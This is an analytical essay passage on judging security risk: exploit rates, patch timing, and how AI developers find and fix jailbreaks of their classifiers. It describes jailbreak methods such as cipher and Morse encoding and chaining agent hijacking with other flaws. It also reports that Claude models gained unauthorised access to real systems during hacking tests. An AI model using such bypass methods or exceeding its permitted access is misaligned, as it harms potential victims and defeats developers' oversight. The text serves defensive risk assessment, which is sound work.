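A short time doesn't prove high risk either. UK AISI measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, and it cautions that the models' answers may be wrong or too advanced for a novice to use.

### Most vulnerabilities are never exploited

There is a good case for giving most flaws a low rating. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software flaws, examined 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with AI's help. Attackers were confirmed to have exploited only 14 of them (1.3%).

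That is close to the rate for software flaws in general. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws, equal to 1.4% of the number published in the same period. The figure was 2.7% in the second half of 2023, and it fell because the number of published flaws grew much faster than the number exploited. Someone who knew only that a flaw had been published could predict that nobody would exploit it and almost always be right.

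Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting head of vulnerability management, said at a conference in October 2026 that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored," MeriTalk reported. He wanted agencies to spend their limited time on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Time that staff spend on flaws nobody will attack is unavailable for fixing those already under attack.

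Gazlay also observed that attackers still get in with the tools they already know. This supports the second premise of the argument from difficulty, that the few people who could exploit a hard flaw are unlikely to try. Someone who can steal a password in an afternoon has little reason to spend a month on an elaborate exploit. The premise is weaker if the hard flaw is the only way to reach something valuable.

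An assessor still can't simply use 1.3% as the likelihood that a difficult flaw will be exploited, because VulnCheck can count only the attacks that someone noticed and reported. It warns that the evidence often appears long after publication, so the percentage will probably rise. Even if it tripled, about 96% of the flaws would remain unexploited.

A bigger problem is that the low rate covers both easy and hard flaws, so it isn't evidence that difficulty deters attackers. Many flaws are in software that hardly anyone uses. Flaws in Windows or ChatGPT aren't typical of the list, and neither are flaws in programs for managing websites, which accounted for a third of the exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The general rate is a sensible starting point, but the assessor should adjust it for the product's popularity, its exposure to the internet and the value of what it protects. It isn't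 a suitable starting point for jailbreaks, because VulnCheck's figures cover software flaws in a public catalogue.

The rate also leaves out how much harm an attack would do, so a flaw that could cause enormous damage may be worth fixing even if an attack is unlikely.

In the same speech, Gazlay also said that his team had used a leading AI model on some very common software. They turned a fairly minor flaw, which could only make a service stop working, into one that let an attacker run their own code on the machine. Someone could reasonably have decided to ignore the original flaw.

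### Flaws that are dangerous only in combination

CAISI made this kind of mistake when it first judged the two ChatGPT Agent flaws "unexploitable". The product's other protections did block attacks that used only those two flaws, but the team got past them by adding agent hijacking.

The account of how the experts first judged the flaws comes from OpenAI, not from the team. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the government's statement, confirms the collaboration but leaves the details to the companies. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent this account, because it shows that the company's security measures were weaker than they looked.

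An assessor who rated the flaws separately on the first day would have scored each one close to zero, and the sum would also have been close to zero. But the attack that combined them worked about half the time, so an attacker who tried twice would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, if the tries were independent.

Checking every combination of flaws is impractical. Twenty flaws form 190 pairs, not counting groups of three or attacks that rely on tricking the AI agent. But assessors can record why they gave a low rating. If they write "Low, because protection X blocks it" rather than "Low, unexploitable", a later reader can check the reason and revisit the rating when an attacker gets past X.

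Having to combine attacks makes an attacker's job harder, because every step has to work. If three steps each succeed 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 51% of the time. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 rely on this by putting barriers at several points on the way to severe harm. The reasoning is sound if the barriers fail independently, but if one trick defeats several of them at once, an assessor who multiplies the probabilities will greatly underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

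The combination of skills required was also unusual. OpenAI credits the discovery to a team that understood both conventional hacking and AI. However, the team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. Attackers who lack one kind of expertise can increasingly get some of it from the product they are attacking.

### Why a judgement about difficulty expires

An assessor who writes "requires expert skill" is describing the tools and knowledge available at the time. A flaw may later become harder to exploit if safeguards improve, as they did between UK AISI's 10-minute and 7-hour tests. More often it becomes easier to exploit, because attackers get better tools or learn more about it.

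AI has already lowered the skill some attacks need. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included a political activist using stolen access to Claude and several financially motivated criminals. Each kept up attacks on multiple victims that, in Anthropic's judgement, would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. "One person couldn't do this" has therefore become a poor argument for a low rating, although these cases can't show how common such attackers are, because Anthropic picked the most notable ones and says they aren't typical.

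UK AISI estimates how fast AI models' hacking ability is growing by measuring the length of the tasks they can complete by themselves, in terms of how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then beat that trend as well. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. AISI calls the measure an inexact predictor, since AI models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. Even so, if a rating depends on an attack being too long or complicated for an AI model, somebody should retest that assumption every few months.

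Publishing a patch can also make a flaw easier to exploit. Anyone can compare the old code with the new, and the differences point to what was wrong, so an attacker doesn't have to find the flaw independently. The attacker still has to build an exploit and reach a system whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

In May 2026, researchers at Miggo Security measured how long it takes to build a working attack from a patch with AI's help. Drupal, a widely used program for running websites, had announced in advance that it would release a critical fix. The researchers set Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to watch the relevant parts of the code. When the patch appeared, the agent isolated the changes, recreated a vulnerable site and helped build a working attack. This took 51 minutes, and a human researcher had to step in at one point when Claude got stuck, according to a column in SC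 Media by Itai Goldman, the company's co-founder.

Goldman estimated that an expert who knew this kind of software well would have needed at least a couple of days without AI. Two eight-hour days are almost twenty times as long as 51 minutes. This is only an estimate, because nobody timed the work without AI, and the advance notice gave the team time to prepare. But attackers can read advance notices too. An assessor who rated the Drupal flaw as hard to exploit the day before the release might have been right at the time, but that rating would have been wrong by the following evening.

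The figures for software in general are less dramatic. VulnCheck found that, among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The median excludes flaws that nobody exploited, so it doesn't mean that a typical flaw comes under attack within 80 days. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at around 200, while the number published rose 45% from the previous half-year, so a newly published flaw has become less likely to come under attack in its first month.

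The median time to exploitation was 80 days, so half of the exploited flaws took longer. An assessor who lowers ratings after a month without an attack would do so too early for many flaws that attackers eventually exploit.

### PHP2Shell: too hard for most attackers

In October 2026, a pair of flaws in PHP, called PHP2Shell, publicly tested these arguments. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, and in some setups an attacker could use the flaws to take over a server without a password. Security researchers had found them in August with help from AI. The PHP Foundation planned to publish a fix on 21 October, but somebody leaked information about them the day before. Government agencies and universities in several countries took websites offline because they expected mass attacks.

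Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the vulnerability on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reported that the internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions.

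Almost all of the attempts seem to have failed. One obstacle was the shuffling of a program's memory layout, which an attacker has to defeat before the exploit will run code reliably. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), Yotam Perkal, a researcher at Pluto Security, said that most of the public exploits, many of them written with AI, didn't work reliably on real systems, but that he "wouldn't count on it staying that way". The exploit was hard to copy as well as to build, so publication didn't immediately give everyone a working version.

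By 26 October there were still no reports of mass exploitation. Attacks had succeeded on decoy servers, but the researcher running those servers had deliberately configured them to favour the attacker. In SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs distinguished between many attempts, an exploit that works on a particular server, and a mass attack that succeeds across many kinds of server. People who had seen many attempts were afraid that a mass attack was under way.

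The security company Dream found that one capable group had broken into 25 servers, some of which allegedly belonged to organisations linked to the US government. The attacks began on 23 October, two days after the fix. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes how the group combined PHP2Shell with Fragnesia, a flaw in the Linux operating system that had been public since May. Fragnesia gives full control of a machine, but only to someone who can already run programs on it. An assessor could reasonably have rated it lower for that reason, until PHP2Shell gave attackers that access. The group went from first connection to lasting control in under 15 minutes.

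Twenty-five servers out of more than a million attempts is a success rate below 1 in 40,000. That rate shouldn't be used as the chance that the next attempt works, because most of the attempts came from people running exploits that had little hope of succeeding, while this group had a working exploit and chose targets it would work on. Kaspersky, another security company, found that the attackers had picked out 240 devices from about 19,000. The Japanese site @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) explains that no single exploit works everywhere, because whether PHP2Shell works depends on how the owner has built and configured the system. It also warns that these narrow conditions don't make the risk low, since attackers who can recognise suitable systems may concentrate on particular organisations.

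About three weeks after the fix, millions of attempts had still led to only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Daniel Card, a security consultant, had seen no sign of mass exploitation, but he told ITPro in *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that nobody can see the whole internet and that earlier break-ins might still come to light.

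The difficulty of the attack gave the owner of an ordinary website good reason to expect less harm than the first headlines suggested. The same reasoning didn't apply to an organisation with one of those firewalls, because it was valuable enough to attract a skilled group and easy for that group to reach. Even for the website owner, the reassurance was temporary. About a week after the fix, at least 32.5 million PHP services were still running vulnerable versions, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), and the security firm Trail of Bits already had an unpublished exploit that its chief executive said worked on standard server setups.

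## How much risk a fast fix removes

The fix had not yet protected the owners of those 32.5 million PHP services, and more attackers now knew about the flaws. To credit a developer for a fast fix, an assessor needs to know how long attackers could exploit the flaw in total and how much of that time depended on the developer's speed.

### The stages of an exposure window

Four events mark out the exposure window:

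1. Somebody creates the flaw, usually by accident.
2. The defender learns of it.
3. The defender releases a fix.
4. The fix is in force everywhere.

"Patched within a day" covers only the time to remediate, from when the defender learned of the flaw to when the fix was released. It leaves out how long the flaw existed before the defender learned of it and how long users took to install the fix.

Suppose a company ships a flawed program and learns of the flaw 200 days later. It releases a fix after another 10 days, and a customer installs the fix 90 days after that. The customer's exposure window is 300 days. Producing the fix in one day instead of ten would have shortened the window to 291 days, a 3% reduction. Finding the flaw in half the time would have shortened it by a third.

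Some of those days are much more dangerous than others, though. A flaw that no attacker knows about can do no harm for years. Say attackers try this one against the customer about once a month until it leaks on day 200, then ten times a day. The customer faces about 7 attempts before the leak, 100 while the company works on the fix, and 900 before installing it. Finishing the fix in one day instead of ten would prevent 90 of these 1,007 attempts, or 9%. If the fix took effect on release, the same speedup would reduce the total from 107 attempts to 17, or by 84%. A fast fix therefore removes the most risk when attackers and the developer learn of a flaw at about the same time and nobody has to install anything.

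The time before discovery is the hardest to measure, because defenders can only work it out afterwards. In 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed old test runs and discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three incidents, out of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, were the only ones. A fast response after the review can't show whether there were others.

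### Who has to install the fix

A hosted AI model runs on its developer's computers, so when the developer replaces a classifier, every later request has to pass the new one. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) puts the time to train a new classifier against a reported jailbreak at 30 to 40 minutes, plus one or two hours to evaluate it. Deploying the classifier could then take days.

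A developer can also switch off a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, after learning of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Because the model was hosted, no user could keep running an old copy. Suspending a model takes it away from legitimate users too, but a developer can do it on the first day, before anybody has worked out a fix.

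Even a central fix can leave a route into the model unprotected. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, so it regularly sends identical test prompts to those platforms and its own to check that each blocks the same content. A better classifier would not have protected the contractor platforms where the classifiers weren't running for eleven months.

Each owner of installed software has to install the fix. The credit-rating company Moody's reported that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws already under attack. If those days run from the release of the fix, a vendor that produces it in one day instead of ten cuts the median customer's wait from 97 days to 88, or about 9%. The release may also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new, as Miggo's researchers did with Drupal. The developer of a hosted model doesn't have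 to release either version.

A developer can't fix copies of model weights it has already released. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one, and classifiers on its servers don't protect copies that run elsewhere. The exposure window for those copies has no end, so the time to remediate doesn't help measure their risk.

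A fast fix also leaves some risk when a model's weights are stolen. In its 2025 report, Anthropic considered the possibility that a thief would remove the model's safeguards and offer it widely. It thought this unlikely, partly because it expected to notice and get the model shut down. A shutdown might close a public website, but it wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

### Ninety minutes out of two weeks

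In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about a security failure at the firms that supply its contractors. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives direct access to AI models, and had used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web, drawing on Anthropic's August Risk Report, reported that this access remained open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed off the access the same day.

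The 90 minutes were less than 0.5% of the two weeks that Mythos Preview was accessible. An instant response would have made almost no difference to that time, while a tip one week earlier would have halved it.

The quick response was still useful. If Anthropic had taken a week to act, the contractors could have used Mythos Preview for 50% longer. But the response time only limits what they could do after the tip, and it isn't evidence about what they had already done.

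The assessor needs other evidence to judge the risk, and some exists. Only a few people were involved, and, as thezvi noted, Anthropic reviewed the logs before judging the risk to be low. A fair summary of the incident would mention the two weeks, the outside tip and the log review as well as the 90 minutes. "Contained within 90 minutes" is accurate, but most readers would think the contractors had access for only 90 minutes.

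### When an attack takes longer than the opening

A fast fix protects better against slow attacks than quick ones. The group that used PHP2Shell needed less than 15 minutes to gain lasting control of a server, so a flaw that stays open for a day gives such attackers almost a hundred times as long as they need. Fixing the flaw within a day would stop an attacker who needs it to stay open for two months.

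Anthropic relied on this difference in May 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards for models that might help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A non-expert who wants to build such a weapon needs a lot of guidance from the model, in dozens of requests over weeks or months.
2. To get it, that person needs a "highly effective universal jailbreak", one that works on most questions in the subject and leaves the answers detailed and accurate.
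3. The most likely way to get one is to find it on the public internet.
4. Such jailbreaks will rarely be public, because they are hard to find and Anthropic will notice and fix them quickly.
5. So attackers will struggle to get guidance for long enough to finish the project.

Anthropic estimated that a jailbreak of this kind would be publicly available on 10 to 20 percent of days, or less. It added that most such jailbreaks would probably make the model's answers worse, which would reduce the risk further.

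This argument is much better than "we fixed it quickly, so the risk is low". It specifies the harm, the attacker and the time the attacker needs, and it covers jailbreaks nobody has found yet. Its fourth premise is partly about difficulty, so the argument doesn't depend on speed alone.

Anthropic's evidence of the difficulty came from a public challenge on an earlier version of its classifiers. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Even with a jailbreak that worked on seven questions, the eighth took at least three more hours. Participants also had a grader that told them how good their answers were, which a real attacker would lack. They needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback for one question.

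On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained less of the expected detail than an unguarded model's answers, though participants usually moved on as soon as they had a passing answer. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers it actually deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to bypass.

Anthropic was then offering up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak so that people would report jailbreaks instead of publishing or selling them. It calculated this as $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. It also thought few people had a reason to look for these jailbreaks, because the classifiers covered a small number of subjects and users with legitimate needs could apply for an exemption.

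The fourth premise's claim about speed rested on the quick classifier training described above. Anthropic expected many fixes to take 1 to 10 days, but fixes for attacks that revealed a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. Separately, it expected each fix to make later jailbreaks harder.

### The share of time a jailbreak is open

Anthropic's report doesn't derive the one-day-in-five-to-ten estimate from a formula, but a simple one shows what it requires. Suppose jailbreaks become public at random, at a steady average rate, and each stays usable for some average time. Multiplying the rate by the duration gives the average number open at once. If a new jailbreak appears every 28 days and lasts 3 days, that average is 3/28, or about 0.11. Some jailbreaks will overlap, so the share of time with at least one open is slightly lower:

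**share of time with at least one open jailbreak = 1 − exp(−rate × mean duration)**

When an average of x jailbreaks are open, the chance that none is open at a given moment is exp(−x), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. The figures below use invented rates and durations for illustration.

| A new public jailbreak appears every | Each lasts 1 day | Each lasts 3 days | Each lasts 10 days | Each lasts 21 days |
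|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 13% | 35% | 76% | 95% |
| 28 days | 4% | 10% | 30% | 53% |
| 280 days | 0.4% | 1% | 4% | 7% |

If a new jailbreak appears every 28 days, a system is open to attack 10% of the time when each jailbreak lasts 3 days, and 53% of the time when each lasts 21 days. So the speed of fixes can matter a great deal. But a developer who takes 21 days to fix each jailbreak and faces a new one every 280 days has a system that is open less of the time than one who takes 3 days and faces a new one every 28 days. An assessor who knows only how fast the fixes are can't tell which row of the table applies.

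Anthropic's estimate therefore implies a limit on how often jailbreaks can appear. If each lasted 10 days, they could appear at most about once every 45 days to stay within one day in five, or about once every 95 days to stay within one in ten. The 10 days run from when the jailbreak becomes public until the fix is in force, so they include the time the developer takes to notice it.

A short average fix time can also hide the jailbreak that matters most. Suppose a developer fixes nine jailbreaks in one day each and a tenth in 21 days. The mean is three days and the median is one day. But the tenth jailbreak accounts for 70% of the total time that jailbreaks were open, and it is the only one useful to somebody who needs weeks of help.

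The most effective jailbreaks may be the slowest to fix. Government testers once built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's usual detection missed them. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, this discovery led to changes that went deeper than a patch for the one exploit. That was probably the right response, but deeper changes generally take longer.

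The share of time that an attacker has a working jailbreak also depends on whose models they can use. If five developers each had one model that could be jailbroken one day in ten, independently of the others, at least one of the five could be jailbroken on 41% of days. Someone planning a weapon could switch between the models, although they would have to learn a new jailbreak each time.

Even a share of 10%, or about 36 days a year, is reassuring only if interruptions spoil the project. An attacker with 60 questions could save them up and ask them all on one of those days. The argument holds only if questions arise as the work goes on, for example when an experiment fails in March and raises a question nobody could have asked in February. This is plausible for laboratory work, which tends to go wrong in unexpected ways. Even then, having to wait for the next jailbreak only delays the attacker.

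### The record after May 2025

About nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) compared the estimate with what had happened. The company was aware of no public universal jailbreak for the new classifiers since their launch. The firms it pays to watch criminal forums hadn't found one in private spaces either, though Anthropic admitted it was hard to tell whether none existed or the firms had failed to get into the right places.

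This appears better than the estimate, which allowed for a public jailbreak on up to one day in five. But Anthropic had been slower than it hoped to fix privately reported jailbreaks, and it promised to return to the subject in its next Risk Report.

So the good result came from the rarity of public jailbreaks, and speed contributed little to it. If no jailbreak becomes public, no public jailbreak is left unfixed, however slow the developer would have been. The record supports the claim that these jailbreaks are hard to find, or at least that people who find them don't publish them. It counts only somewhat against the claim that Anthropic can fix them quickly, because Anthropic bases its response speed partly on whether a jailbreak is public, and it might have worked faster on a public one.

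Nine months is also a short time to observe something rare. If a public jailbreak appeared every three months on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in nine months. At that rate, if each lasted 21 days, one would be open about 21% of the time, slightly more than the one day in five at the top of Anthropic's range. Nine months without one makes a rate that high unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and a higher rate is even less likely. This calculation also assumes that Anthropic would have noticed any public jailbreak.

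In 2025, Anthropic listed offline monitoring, which uses slower and more powerful classifiers to search past conversations, as a possible way to find jailbreaks in actual use. By February 2026, it had given this lower priority because the results hadn't been useful enough to act on. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's August report showed that UK AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A developer that depends heavily on one outside team to find jailbreaks may take a long time to notice new ones whenever that team is busy with something else.

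The estimate covers only public jailbreaks, and a private one could stay open far longer. Someone who keeps a jailbreak secret can use it until the developer learns of it or closes it by accident. Fast patching doesn't shorten that period, because the time to remediate starts only when the developer learns of the jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic called it unlikely that an attacker would find a jailbreak well before the bounty hunters and other researchers did. In February 2026 it called this "plausible", though still less likely than an attacker using a public jailbreak.

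Attackers may also avoid the classifiers without a jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic decided that if its classifiers failed and the model answered harmful requests as a result, it would treat the failure as somewhat worse than an open universal jailbreak, though it expected such failures to be rare. The contractors with the stolen key had similar access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks without a break. Only a few people had it, but it is close to the weeks of steady access that the argument assumes attackers won't get.

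### When one session is enough

Anthropic's argument depends on its first premise, that the attacker needs help for weeks. The company said in both reports that it wasn't confident about this. A non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session with the model and then carry it out without further help. Anthropic thought that people with months to spend on a weapon would gain far more from repeated advice as they ran into problems than from one conversation.

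thezvi agreed that repeated advice is more dangerous, but thought a single interaction could still help a lot. A group may already have most of what it needs and be stuck on one or two problems, and one good answer could remove them. In the August report Anthropic had argued that its models' poor strategic judgement made a single conversation unlikely to be of much use. thezvi objected that the attacker may not lack strategy at all, and may only need a particular fact or technique.

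The disagreement matters because fast fixes do very little against a patient attacker who needs only one session. Suppose again that a public jailbreak appears every 28 days on average, and the attacker is willing to wait 90 days for one. If each jailbreak lasts 21 days, the chance that at least one is open during those 90 days is about 98%. If each lasts 3 days, the chance is about 96%. The faster fix cuts the share of time with an open jailbreak from 53% to 10%, but it hardly affects this attacker, provided the attacker hears of the jailbreak while it still works.

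Making jailbreaks rarer helps much more. If one appears every 280 days and lasts 3 days, the patient attacker's chance falls to about 28%.

Anthropic also addressed the possibility that its first premise is wrong. Its classifiers also try to block requests that need only a short reply, and most jailbreaks seem to make the answers worse. It conceded that it was less sure of the protection in that case. Both points concern how hard it is to attack successfully, so an assessor who accepts them should credit that difficulty rather than count the fast fixes again.

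### Harm that outlasts the fix

A fix ends some harms but not others. If criminals are using a flaw to send spam from a company's servers, the spam stops when the company closes the flaw, and closing it in half the time roughly halves the harm. If they are using it to copy customers' medical records, the harm is largely done once they have the copy. For the same reason, CISA requires a forensic check as well as a patch in its most urgent cases.

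When the harm happens once and can't be reversed, the assessor has to compare how quickly the developer can fix the flaw with how quickly attackers can exploit it. Suppose attackers already know of a flaw, and the theft takes two days on average but is equally likely at any moment until it happens. A fix that takes 30 days is almost certainly too late, and one that takes 10 days has a 99% chance of being too late. That chance falls to 39% for a fix that takes one day and 12% for one that takes six hours.

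A developer who cuts the time to fix a vulnerability from 30 days to 10 removes almost no risk, but going from 10 days to one removes a great deal. A risk assessment therefore can't use one fixed definition of "fast", because a response time that is excellent against one attacker may be useless against another.

Knowledge is hard to take back once a model has given it out. If a jailbroken model has explained how to get past a difficult step in making a weapon, a new classifier can stop it from explaining the step again, but the person who asked still has the answer. If the model has found an unknown flaw in widely used software, the attacker can keep using that flaw after the model's developer has closed the jailbreak. How long the flaw remains exploitable then depends on the software's maker, who may not know about it.

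In the contractor case, thezvi thought it unlikely that anyone had used Mythos Preview for biological weapons. He worried most about distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. The second model may acquire some of the first one's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Withdrawing the API key stopped the contractors from collecting more answers, but if any of them had already given a large set to someone else, that person could still train a model on it.

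## Whether a fix removes one flaw or the whole class

A developer who fixes a flaw within hours may have stopped only the reported exploit. If the underlying weakness remains, an attacker may need only a small change to the exploit to get back in.

Suppose a shop's website has a search box that passes whatever visitors type straight to the customer database. Anyone who types a database command there can read other customers' orders. The developers could block the reported exploit by rejecting searches that contain its command. This takes an hour, but an attacker can get past the block by writing the command differently. They could remove the weakness by making the database treat everything from the search box as text to look for, which takes a few days and stops every command typed there. Or they could redesign the site so that every page has to use a connection that keeps commands separate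 from visitors' text. That might take months, but it would also protect the login page and any pages added later.

Blocking the exploit is usually the fastest fix because the developers only need to know what the attacker typed, but it may remove the least risk. They have to work out why the attack succeeded to remove the weakness, and rebuild parts of the site that seem to work to change the design.

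A quick block can still be the right first step. Suppose attackers make one attempt a day while they have a working exploit. They need two weeks to get around a block, and can then use the new exploit for 30 days before anyone notices. If the developers block the first exploit after one day and stop there, attackers make 31 attempts. If the developers take ten days and remove the weakness, attackers make 10. If they block the exploit after one day and remove the weakness after ten, attackers make only one. "Fixed within a day" could describe the best or the worst of these responses, so an assessor should ask what the developers released that day and whether they followed it up.

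### Patched flaws that came back

Since 2019 Google has tracked zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a public fix exists. Many are variants, meaning different exploits of a weakness that somebody had already reported or patched. Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software. In the team's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) found that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected that year (25%) were closely related to flaws already public. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 variants among 18 zero-days by mid-June 2022. For all of 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reported 17 variants among 41 zero-days (41%).

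Some of the variants needed very little work. One group exploited Internet Explorer four times in about a year, each time through the same kind of mistake in how the browser tracked memory. Microsoft's patch for the second of these flaws didn't stop the original exploit. A further patch in November 2019 did, and also closed another route. But by January 2020 the group had a new exploit that differed from an earlier one by a few lines.

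In June 2020, Microsoft patched a flaw in how Windows handles printing. The patch changed the form of the message an attacker had to send but left the underlying weakness in place. Project Zero reported this in September, with a working attack. Four months later, Microsoft released a more complete patch, which checks that Windows copies data only within the message.

Stone observed that vendors often block only the path used in the exploit they were shown. She also acknowledged that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw thoroughly. Narrow fixes help attackers because attackers take the path of least resistance, as Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, put it.

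The 41% is the share of detected zero-days that reused a known weakness, not the share of patches that fail. Google detected 69 zero-days in 2021, and attackers used variants of seven of them in 2022. That suggests that roughly one zero-day in ten returned as a variant within about a year, not counting any variants that nobody noticed.

*When Patches Fail*, by the security company Netlas, cites research in which 15.5% of security patches needed a further fix, whether or not anyone had attacked the gap. It also cites a study of 8,100 patches in which vendors had not publicly disclosed 84.6% of the unreliable ones as incomplete. An assessor therefore can't assume that a patch is complete because no second fix has been announced.

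The rise from 25% to 41% is harder to interpret. Google thought defenders might have become better at recognising variants, attackers might be using more of them, or fixes might have become less thorough. It considered a mixture likely. The numbers are also small, and Stone doubted that one of the six variants from 2020 had been exploited by attackers.

A vendor can also patch a flaw quickly but incompletely. Microsoft released a patch for SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 8 July 2025, but attackers could bypass it, so organisations that installed it the next day remained exposed. PatchDayAlert's *The patch that wasn't* attributed this failure to the patch's scope rather than to speed.

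There is some evidence that changing the design works better than fixing flaws one at a time. In 2022 the major browsers added defences intended to make whole groups of flaws harder to exploit. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that browsers accounted for 26 of the 69 zero-days in 2021 but less than 10% in 2025. Charrier and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the defences were working, although they also thought attackers had become better at hiding.

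However, the total number of zero-days rose from 78 in 2024 to 90 in 2025, and 39 of the 90 were in operating systems. When attackers broke out of a browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, they went through the operating system or the hardware. A browser maker can fairly claim to have reduced the risk from its own product, but the computer's owner has gained less if attackers can reach the same files another way.

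### Why a jailbreak may have no single defect

The shop's developers can point to the code that let visitors' text run as a command, but a classifier safeguard usually has no specific piece of code that lets a jailbreak through. Its developer trains it on examples of harmful and harmless requests, and it learns a boundary between them that depends on a vast number of internal values. A jailbreak is a harmful request that falls on the harmless side of that boundary. Training the classifier on the jailbreak moves the boundary, but nobody can inspect the values to confirm that all similar requests are now blocked. Anthropic noted in June 2026 that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

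Attackers and legitimate users sometimes want the same thing. The technique Amazon's researchers reported got Claude Fable 5 to find flaws in software, which defenders also need to do. On his blog, Willison (2026) quoted an argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic's new classifier blocks nearly all uses of the technique, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

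A developer can restrict who may use an ability instead of trying to recognise every harmful request. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive hacking and biology help for people and organisations it has vetted. This is closer to a design change, because a stranger can't become a vetted user by rewording a prompt. An attacker could still, for example, steal a vetted user's account or jailbreak the safeguards that block everyone else.

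Developers can also redesign the classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), researchers at Anthropic combined separate classifiers with probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal states. According to Anthropic, these states can reflect that a request seems harmful before the model starts to reply. In principle this makes rewording less useful, because an attacker has to disguise the request from the probe while keeping it clear enough for the model to answer.

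Over more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack on the new system got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so it didn't achieve this by blocking many ordinary requests. But an attack that got seven of the eight answers would have counted as a failure, and an attacker may need only some of them.

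### How far a fix for one jailbreak reaches

A fix for one jailbreak can stop others, even when there is no single defect to remove. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six known jailbreaking strategies. They gave each defence one successful example of each strategy and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations for the defences to train on. They then tried new attacks that used the same strategies, and unseen variants. For instance, one strategy hides a harmful request by encoding it. The examples used a simple letter-substitution cipher or numbers that stand for characters, and the variant used Morse code.

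The best defence, a retrained classifier, cut the success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and by 93.6% for the variants. An attacker who changed the method kept only 6.4% of the original success rate, but that was about 16 times the 0.4% kept by one who didn't. A simpler defence, which filtered out text matching certain patterns, also did well against the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the variants. The filter behaved more like a block on particular exploits, while the classifier had learned something about the strategy behind them.

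Anthropic ran a larger test of the same method for its 2025 safeguards report. It split about 16,000 prompts from past red-teaming into an earlier and a later half, then built a classifier in 30 to 40 minutes by training it on imitations of the earlier attacks. With this classifier, the success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting the prompts by date makes this a better test than splitting them at random, because a developer always has to defend against attacks that come after the fix. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old safeguards, so they had no chance to adapt to the new classifier. The result is good evidence that a fix can stop attacks people were already going to make, but weaker evidence about attacks designed to get around it.

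The 0.53% success rate also doesn't show whether the successful attacks shared a method. If the later half contained 8,000 prompts, about 42 still worked. Those might have been isolated successes that no attacker could repeat, or all might have used one method that the new classifier missed. In the second case, an attacker who knew that method would succeed far more than 0.53% of the time.

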